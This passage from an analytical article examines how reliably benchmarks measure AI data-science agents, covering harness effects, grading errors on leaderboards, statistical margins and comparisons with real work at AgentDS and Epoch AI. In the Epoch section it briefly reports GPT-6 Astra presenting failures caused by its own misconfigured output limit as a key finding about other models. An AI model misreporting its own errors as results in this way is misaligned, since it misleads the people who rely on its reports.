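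Li and colleagues ran one model, MiMo-V2.5, in five harnesses:

| Harness | Tasks passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Build | 190 | 46.34% |
| Claude Code | 183 | 44.63% |
| DataSpace-Agent | 161 | 39.27% |
| Codex | 143 | 34.88% |
| Smolagents | 127 | 30.98% |

With the model held fixed, accuracy differed by 15.36 percentage points between the best and worst harnesses. When Li and colleagues instead kept DataSpace-Agent as the harness and changed the model, accuracy ranged from 28.54% for MiniMax M3 to 66.34% for Grok 4.5, the best result in the study. The model mattered more than the harness, but the harness could still change how models ranked. MiMo-V2.5 beat Claude Sonnet 5 by 39.27% to 32.93% when both used DataSpace-Agent, but it would rank below Claude if its Smolagents result were used instead.

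Chance alone is very unlikely to produce a 15-point gap on 410 tasks. If all five harnesses were equally good, the average gap between the best and worst would be at most about five or six points. Part of the gap may come from how long each harness let the model work, since the harnesses shared a time limit but not a limit on actions.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found much smaller differences when they compared a change of harness with a plain rerun. They ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice in each of three harnesses on 150 hard DABstep questions:

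| Harness | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 74.0% | 74.7% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 72.0% | 76.0% |
| OpenCode | 71.3% | 75.3% |

Claude Code ranked first among the harnesses in the first round and last in the second, so a researcher who had run each harness once could have published either ranking. On a set of hard software-repair tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness.

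Larger effects appeared only with particular pairings of model and harness. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on software repair, and this gap coincided with OpenCode not continuing long responses that had been cut off. Such mismatches between model and harness are probably more likely in DataSpace than in DABstep, because DataSpace agents have to read videos and long PDFs as well as tables. DataSpace also tested only one model across the harnesses and reports no reruns, so 15 points may not be typical.

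Some harness effects are faults in the harness or its setup. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) compared five harnesses and found that several started coding tasks in the wrong Python environment. Imports failed and the agent kept retrying, which would look like weak programming in a table of scores. Liu and Han cite another study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

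### Errors in the scoring software

The software that grades and records the runs can also be wrong. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) audited two public leaderboards from their published records, without running any agent. They were the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) and the leaderboard for τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service test τ-bench. Liu found four errors, none of which produced an implausible number.

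| What went wrong | Effect | Check that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| HAL counted some model calls twice when adding up costs | Cost exactly doubled in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46, which distorts comparisons of cost and accuracy | Count each call once, and print the ratio of the logged total to that figure |
| HAL's grader never ran on about half of one agent's conversations, and HAL stored them as failures | A 13-point gap between two harnesses was false; 48 of 351 pairwise orderings of runs reversed | Report the share of runs that the grader scored |
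| HAL's records listed the grader's own actions as the agent's | 68% of 2,334 records affected; the scores did not change | Label every action with who or what produced it |
| New versions of τ²-bench's grading software gave old runs different scores | One model rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth; four files lost 59 to 82 points | Name the grader version beside each score, and publish what changed task by task |

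HAL ran the same models in a harness written for the airline test and in its own general-purpose harness. The grader ran only when a conversation formally closed, for example when the simulated customer replied with a stop signal. The general-purpose harness usually sent a last message and quit, so only 51% of its conversations were graded, compared with 98% for the airline harness. When Liu graded the missing conversations under the benchmark's own rule, the general-purpose harness's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, and the two harnesses tied.

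Much of that gain came from tasks that an agent passes by leaving the database unchanged. On tasks that require a change, accuracy rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. Still, in 23 of the ungraded conversations, the agent had made the required change but HAL had recorded a failure.

In the τ²-bench case, the fix that moved a model up to fifth place was correct, and the maintainers had announced it. The four collapsed scores came from a later, faulty check that misidentified the type of run, rebuilt the test without some of its tools, and printed the results anyway. HAL's maintainers confirmed their three errors within five weeks and added notices to the leaderboard, but the old numbers remain there.

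These were mostly customer-service tests, but a data-science benchmark also can't grade anything until some event occurs, such as the agent submitting a file. On IDA-Bench, o3's small share of valid submissions showed that its low score had little to do with its analysis.

### A second grader

Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), engineers at Meta, measured how much scores depend on the grading model. *Benchmark Factory* describes a system that builds coding benchmarks from a company's past code changes. The engineers ran every agent setting three times on two of these benchmarks, which have 105 and 150 tasks. GPT-5.5 then graded the results twice and Claude Opus 4.8 graded them once.

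Up to one in six verdicts flipped between identical runs. Total scores vary less than single verdicts because flips in opposite directions cancel out. If 25 of 150 verdicts flip at random, the total typically changes by about five tasks, or three percentage points.

Claude and GPT-5.5, used as graders, ranked the agents in the same order, but Claude's scores were about 11.5 points higher. A company that switched from GPT-5.5 to Claude between two tests could easily mistake that difference for progress. The stable order is reassuring, although the agents seem to have differed mainly in reasoning effort. Neither grader scored its own maker's model against a competitor's, where a bias could change the ranking.

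Shahidi and colleagues also had engineers review 58 verdicts that GPT-5.5 gave on their main benchmarks. The engineers judged 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. All five wrong verdicts were fails that should have been passes, on tasks whose descriptions left out details the grader required.

LongDS, the benchmark of long analysis sessions, also uses a model as its grader. Xu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which agreed with people on 93% of answers in a blind check. It was also one of the five models they tested and came last, so any bias towards its own answers cannot have helped it much.

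Scripted graders also involve choices, such as whether to accept a table with an extra column. DataSpace rejects such a table, while ELT-Bench accepts it. Li and colleagues examined 136 failures by Grok 4.5 and found that 60 occurred because the agent had the result it needed but added or omitted columns in the final table. ELT-Bench's rule would have raised the model's accuracy from 66% to 81% if all 60 tables had only extra columns, but some lacked a column, so the true effect must be smaller.

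### Margins of error on 68 and 500 tasks

Even a perfect grader leaves uncertainty, because a benchmark contains only a sample of the tasks an agent might face. For a score p on n independent tasks, the standard error is

SE = √[p(1 − p) / n]

and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side. For an agent that passes half the tasks, this gives:

| Number of tasks | Standard error | 95% interval |
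|---|---|---|
| 68 | 6.1 points | 38.1% to 61.9% |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 45.6% to 54.4% |

On 68 tasks, a score of 50% is compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 40% to 60%. Halving the width of that interval takes four times as many tasks. The interval also does not account for grading errors, so it would not have revealed HAL's missing grades.

Two agents can be compared more precisely when they attempt the same tasks, because a hard task tends to lower both scores. Small benchmarks can still miss large differences. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a difference of a dozen points between two harnesses only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of about five points four times in five. *ScienceIDE* (2026) reports scores of 67.1%, 64.6% and 63.1% for three leading models on its 85 hard tasks, and rightly warns against treating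 this ranking as established.

### Why 2,225 answers are not 2,225 tests

LongDS has only 68 tasks, but each is a session of about 33 requests, which makes 2,225 graded answers. The answers within a session are not independent, because all the requests use the same data and a wrong result early on can spoil many later ones. The margin of error for a score of 50% is therefore larger than the 2.1 points it would be if all the answers were independent. In the extreme case, where an agent gets every request in a session right or every one wrong, the whole session provides no more information than a single answer.

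Statisticians handle this by calculating an effective sample size. If each session has m answers, and ρ is the correlation between two answers in the same session, then

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If answers within a task are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), all 2,225 count as independent. If they are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), they are equivalent to only about 68 independent answers, and the margin of error is 11.9 points. Xu and colleagues resampled whole tasks and obtained margins of about seven points, which corresponds to roughly 200 independent answers and a correlation of about one third. Putting all 2,225 answers into the standard-error formula would make the results look more than three times as precise as they are.

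Rerunning the same 68 tasks would average out the agent's luck on them, but it would not show how well the agent does on other tasks.

Agents that check their answers by repeating a task face a similar difficulty. *A Design Space for Data Agents* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined the ten best entries to the KDD Cup. By default, the runner-up's agent repeated a task until four attempts agreed, and six of the ten entries reused prepared evidence, such as tables extracted from documents, across attempts. If an extracted table contains an error, every attempt inherits it and the attempts may agree on a wrong answer. The winning agent chose its source tables by repeated voting. On two tasks, none of its five rounds of voting selected a table that a model-written solution had used.

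### One success in several attempts, or success every time

Researchers often give an agent k attempts at each task and report one of two measures. One counts a task as passed if at least one attempt succeeds, and the other counts it only if all k succeed. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the expected scores are

at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

all successes = pᵏ

If an agent has a 70% chance of solving a task on each of three independent attempts, it scores 97.3% on a lenient measure that requires at least one success and 34.3% on a strict measure that requires three. A reader who doesn't know which measure a paper used could think the same agent is nearly perfect or poor.

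An agent's average pass rate per attempt and the share of tasks it passes at least once are usually closer together than they would be if every task were equally hard. If an agent passes the same 70% of tasks every time, both measures are 70%. *D3-Gym* (Moussa, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a version of Qwen3-32B that passed 18.9% of ScienceAgentBench tasks per attempt on average and 27.4% at least once in three attempts. The second figure would have been 47% if the model had the same chance of passing every task, but when it failed a task once, it usually failed all three times.

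For unattended work, whether an agent passes every trial of a task matters more than its overall pass rate. In *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra passed 72% of its trials, but it passed every trial on only three research campaigns, apparently half of the total. A laboratory that relied on it could not know in advance whether a particular run would succeed.

Success in at least one attempt is useful when someone can recognise the good result, for instance by checking a program against known outputs. Data analyses seldom come with such a check, and picking the right attempt without one is difficult. In OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), for example, running up to eight attempts and keeping the one in which the agent reported the most confidence raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, only from 41.6% to 44.4%.

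### Scores that outlive their models

Papers often cite the best result from a benchmark's first publication long after newer agents have passed it. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, November 2026) cites best scores of 34.1% on DSBench and 32.4% on ScienceAgentBench as evidence that agents remain unreliable. Both scores came from agents that were about two years old by then. The paper's main argument, that scientific data can mislead an agent without any error message, also rests on other evidence.

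The 34.1% figure for DSBench comes from *How Far Are Data Science Agents from Becoming Data Science Experts?* (2024), which introduced the benchmark with 466 analysis tasks and 74 modelling tasks. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT agent had surpassed human performance on DSBench "by a significant margin", so the figure was badly out of date more than a year before Kuznetsov and colleagues cited it.

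Up-to-date results are harder to find for ScienceAgentBench. The best entry on HAL's *ScienceAgentBench* leaderboard is o3 with 33.33%, or 34 of 102 tasks. The original paper's figure was one task lower, but it allowed three attempts per task and o3's score comes from a single run, so the two are not directly comparable. The leaderboard lists o3 again at 9.80%, apparently in another harness. It includes no models from 2026, so it shows how little 2025 agents had improved but not how current ones perform. Even new papers sometimes use old models. *SciNav* (2026), for example, reports 16.1% on the benchmark for its agent using a May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

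Other benchmarks suggest that a current agent would do much better. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) collects several examples, including CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published results. The top agent completed 21% of its hardest tasks in 2024, but a late-2025 model reached 78%, and the benchmark's maintainers have declared *CORE-Bench Hard* solved. On MLE-bench, the best score rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026. On DABstep, *DS-STAR* led the public leaderboard in September 2025 with 45.2% on the hard questions, while all six of Liu and Han's runs a year later scored above 71% on a sample of them. A newer model likewise accounted for ELT-Bench's rise from 2 passing tables to 46.

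The closest comparison for scientific work is Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*, which has 70 tasks from researchers' own projects. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, leads it with 68.1%. Claude Opus 5 led the launch results that Terminal-Bench published in August, but three newer models now rank above it.

GPT-5.4 did less well on D3-Gym, whose 565 tasks resemble those of ScienceAgentBench, solving only 38.66% of a sample of 75. But a language model wrote the grading scripts. When Moussa and colleagues compared model-written scripts with human-written ones on 50 other tasks, the model-written scripts rejected 34% of the correct programs and accepted 9% of the incorrect ones. If those error rates also hold for the sample, GPT-5.4's true success rate was about 52%.

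Moussa and colleagues also repaired twelve faults in ScienceAgentBench, including nine unclear instructions. The repairs changed their own models' average scores by no more than about two tasks, so such faults do not explain why the published scores are so low. A direct answer would require running a current model on the repaired version more than once, in a named harness.

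## Whether scores predict performance in real data-science work

A benchmark score shows only how well an agent does on the benchmark's tasks, even if the agent is current, the grader is sound and the score is based on several runs. A company wants to know how the agent would do on the company's tasks. Researchers could find out by comparing benchmark scores with experts' grades for real assignments, by testing agents and people under fair conditions, or by tracking what happens when an organisation uses an agent every day.

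### Comparing benchmark scores with graded work

The most direct test would have experts grade a group of agents on real assignments, then calculate the correlation between those grades and the agents' benchmark scores. The group would have to be fairly large, because with only eight agents, a measured correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.94. With thirty agents, the interval runs from 0.45 to 0.85.

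Random error in either score also weakens the correlation:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores, where 1 means that a repeat would rank the agents identically and 0 means that the scores are pure noise. If the benchmark scores have a reliability of 0.8 and the experts' grades 0.6, even a perfect relationship would appear as a correlation of 0.69. Experts often disagree about whether an analysis is sound, so assuming 0.6 is not especially pessimistic.

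A high correlation between benchmark scores and performance in real data-science work could be misleading, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. If a study included models from several years, even a mathematics test might predict the quality of their data analysis. To show that a data-science benchmark measures something more specific than general ability, researchers would have to compare models of about the same age, or check that the benchmark predicts analytical work better than a mathematics test does.

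### The AgentDS competition

In *AgentDS Technical Report*, Luo, Du and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with people on 17 prediction challenges from six industries. The challenges included forecasting demand for a shop and detecting insurance fraud. The researchers generated the data themselves and put some of the useful information in images, text and other files outside the main table. In October 2025, 29 teams totalling 80 people worked on the challenges for ten days, using any AI tools they liked. Eight AI systems afterwards attempted the same challenges alone.

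The scoring is relative. A team that ranks r-th among the n entrants in a challenge scores

q = (n + 1 − r) / n

so third place among 20 entrants earns 0.9. A team that does not enter a challenge scores zero for it. The overall score is the average within each industry, averaged again over the six industries.

| Entrant | How it worked | Overall score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best team | People with AI tools, 10 days | 0.860 | 1 |
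| MorphMind | Agent, 10 minutes per challenge | 0.510 | 9 |
| Claude Code | Agent, 10 minutes per challenge | 0.458 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | One prompt per challenge | 0.415 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One prompt per challenge | 0.391 | 11 |
| Julius AI | Agent, 10 minutes per challenge | 0.382 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | One prompt per challenge | 0.325 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One prompt per challenge | 0.216 | 14 |
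| GPT-4o | One prompt per challenge | 0.183 | 14 |
| Median team | People with AI tools, 10 days | 0.156 | 15 |

Some systems share a rank because Luo and colleagues compared each system separately with the teams. All three agents used Claude Opus 4.7 and could run and revise their code. Luo and colleagues conclude from these results and the teams' accounts that human expertise remains essential.

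### How fair the comparison was

An agent spent at most 170 minutes on all 17 challenges, whereas a team of up to four people had ten days and up to 100 submissions per challenge. The teams could see their test scores, so they could keep the attempt that happened to fit the test rows best. An agent could also keep its best submission, but it didn't have time to make many in the ten minutes allowed per challenge.

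More time might not have helped every agent, since Claude Opus 4.7 scored slightly higher with a single prompt than inside Julius AI, a data-analysis tool that let it revise its work. But ten minutes is very little for a task that involves training models on images. Running the same agents for an hour and for a day would show how much of the gap came from the time limit.

Scoring skipped challenges as zero favoured the agents. A team that won every challenge in two industries and skipped the other four would score 0.333, which is lower than the scores of five of the eight AI systems. If every team had entered every challenge, the median would have been about 0.5, so the actual median of 0.156 suggests that many teams skipped most of them. MorphMind placed ninth among 29 teams, in the top third, but its score of 0.510 means that it beat only about half of the teams that entered a typical challenge.

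All the AI systems except GPT-4o also ran on newer models than the teams could have used in October 2025. A reader can't calculate the net effect of these advantages and disadvantages, so the ranks are a poor measure of how agents compare with people.

The competition also did not include a group of people working without AI. Luo and colleagues state that people and AI together outperform either alone, but the competition could only test whether they outperform AI alone. Even that comparison does not separate the effect of human judgment from the effect of ten days of extra work.

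The teams' reports are better evidence that expertise mattered. In the healthcare challenges, several participants compared patients' vital signs with medically normal ranges and used them to build indicators of recovery. Others chose a model with a slightly worse validation score because they suspected the top-scoring one was overfitted. Several teams tried autonomous agents, then went back to directing the AI themselves. One cited the agents' cost and the amount of prompting they needed. These accounts make it plausible that people's knowledge improved the results, but the participants were describing their own contributions, and they were using 2025 tools.

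The AgentDS challenges were also built to reward such knowledge. Luo and colleagues checked that a standard method applied to the main table alone did worse than methods that used the extra files well. This is a reasonable way to test whether an agent notices a useful image, but many real assignments have no decisive information outside the table. A failure on AgentDS is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would fail in ordinary work.

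Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. An agent in eleventh place could be almost as accurate as the winner or far behind. Luo and colleagues generated the data, so they can calculate the best achievable result for each challenge. Each system's distance from that limit would be more informative than its rank.

How to compare people and agents fairly depends on what the reader wants to learn. To compare ability, both need the same files, time and number of attempts. Small human groups outscored most agents on DSAgentBench and KramaBench under roughly these conditions. A manager deciding whether to give work to people or agents needs to know how well each performs under the best realistic conditions, and what each costs. AgentDS gave people close to their best conditions but limited agents to ten minutes, so its results don't suit either purpose well.

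### Tasks from scientists' own work

The tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science come from researchers' own projects and are meant to be closer to real work. They include statistical inference, sensor calibration and image reconstruction, along with some work outside data science, such as proving theorems. Scripts grade what the agent produces.

Claude Opus 5 led at the August launch with 30.0%, and GPT-6 Astra now scores 68.1%, more than twice as high. A company that ruled out agents because of the August score would already need to reconsider.

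Neither figure estimates the share of scientists' computing work that an agent can do, because even tasks from real laboratories can form an unrepresentative sample. Terminal-Bench accepted 7.6% of 920 proposals. Reviewers looked for tasks that a script could check and that agents, including leading systems, found difficult. The difficulty requirement excludes routine jobs that agents already do well, which lowers the score relative to ordinary work. Requiring a checkable result probably raises the score, since it leaves out work whose quality only an expert could judge.

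### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on the work its staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round in *The Epoch Brief*. In October, six models attempted 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and received about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

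*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores work by the share of listed requirements it meets, with 100% meaning that Epoch could hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. The paper considers this a failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. The requirements that the models met may also have been the easier ones.

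A second round followed on 17 November, which Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* It again tested six models, and people graded the work by hand. No model met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

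| Model | Round | Epoch's benchmark index | Work requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | about level with Fable 5.2 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |

The index figure for Fable 5.2 comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in a later issue of *The Epoch Brief*. The index and the work scores agreed fairly well for the two leading models in October, but not in November. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's new version did much better at Epoch's work than its previous one, while OpenAI's did not improve.

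The mismatch may arise partly because an index doesn't show what each model is good at. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks down the index for the previous versions. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points overall but trailed by three on software engineering. Two models with the same total could therefore differ considerably on work that depends mostly on software engineering.

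Chance is another possible reason. If the November round also had 11 tasks, and the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the average gap would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. A gap of 17 would then be only a little more than two standard errors from zero. The result is a good reason to doubt that an index is reliable for choosing between two leading models, but it doesn't show how well the index predicts performance at work across a wider range of weaker and stronger models.

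No model passed any task, but Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try. Dropping tasks that models can do always makes them look further from automating the work than they are.

Whether a result counts as a success also depends on the standard. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor, but not of an Epoch employee, on the analysis of a data center, one of the tasks closest to ordinary data analysis. An organisation that normally pays contractors for such work could reasonably count that as a success.

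### What executable tasks leave out

Epoch's results partly support executable benchmarks. The leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, which these benchmarks mostly test. The models did worse when they had to decide what was worth doing or what a result meant. In the November round, models working on research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

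One failure from October shows why a correct computation may not be enough. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grader that compared the failure rate with a stored value would have accepted 22%, but a competent analyst would have questioned the data, found the limit and rerun the experiment.

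Such graders also rarely test whether an agent can explain a result to its readers. When Epoch asked for a graphic in its house style and supplied many examples, Fable 5.1 put too much information in its chart, while a designer made a simple one. Using a model as the judge may not solve this problem, since Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

Most benchmarks also give the agent the question to answer. Terminal-Bench does this on purpose, because its aim is for agents to carry out demanding technical work while scientists define the questions, form hypotheses and interpret the results. That aim is fair, but a high score would then show only that an agent is a useful assistant, which is less than competence at the whole job.

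Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reach a similar view of three benchmarks of paid office and freelance work. The tasks are self-contained and the agent delivers its work once, whereas people usually go back and forth with a client about what is wanted. Brand and Burnham expect that if agents scored very high, workers would spend less time doing tasks and more time planning them and checking the output.

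Time spent checking an agent's work reduces the time it saves. Suppose an analysis takes ten hours: two to settle the question, six to write and run the code, and two to interpret the results. An agent that did all the coding would save six hours, but only three if the analyst needed three hours to check its work. An agent with a lower benchmark score could save more time if its work were easier to check, which a score based only on final answers would not measure.

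### Evidence on prediction and daily use

None of these studies measures the correlation between scores on executable data-science benchmarks and experts' grades for real assignments. Brand and Burnham expect progress on the benchmarks they reviewed to correlate with real usefulness, but they do not test this. Epoch's comparison of an index with graded work comes closest, but the index covers many abilities besides data analysis, and six models would be too few for a precise estimate.

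Benchmarks of paid work are not a simple standard either, because their results differ too much. In February 2026, the best scores on the three that Brand and Burnham reviewed were 74%, 30% and 4%. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved both the 30% and the 4%. The 4% was on the Remote Labor Index, which uses 240 real freelance projects and has people judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The projects had taken freelancers an average of 29 hours each.

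The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported a best result of 15.8% on that index, for Claude Fable 5 in an improved harness. The projects include some data analysis, but also animation, architecture and audio, so the overall score is weak evidence about an analyst's work. Validating DABstep or KramaBench against the index would require grades for the data-analysis projects alone.

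There is even less evidence from daily use. Epoch now partly automates the basic charts that Fable 5.1 learned to make acceptably. This changes how people work, but it is one simple task at one organisation. The AgentDS teams that gave up on autonomous agents are evidence in the other direction, though their competition took place a year earlier.

A company could get much better evidence by randomly assigning incoming requests to analysts who use an agent and analysts who do not. It would record the total time, including checking, and have experts re-examine a sample of the finished work from both groups. User complaints would not be enough, because an error can go unnoticed for months.

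Even that experiment would need several agents with clearly different scores to show much about benchmarks. Companies tend to adopt only the highest-scoring agents, and among agents that all score between 85% and 90%, differences in harness and luck could easily outweigh differences in what the benchmark measures. The correlation would then look weak even if the benchmark were good at distinguishing competent agents from incompetent ones. The company would therefore need to include some weaker agents, on work where an expert could catch their mistakes before anyone relied on them.
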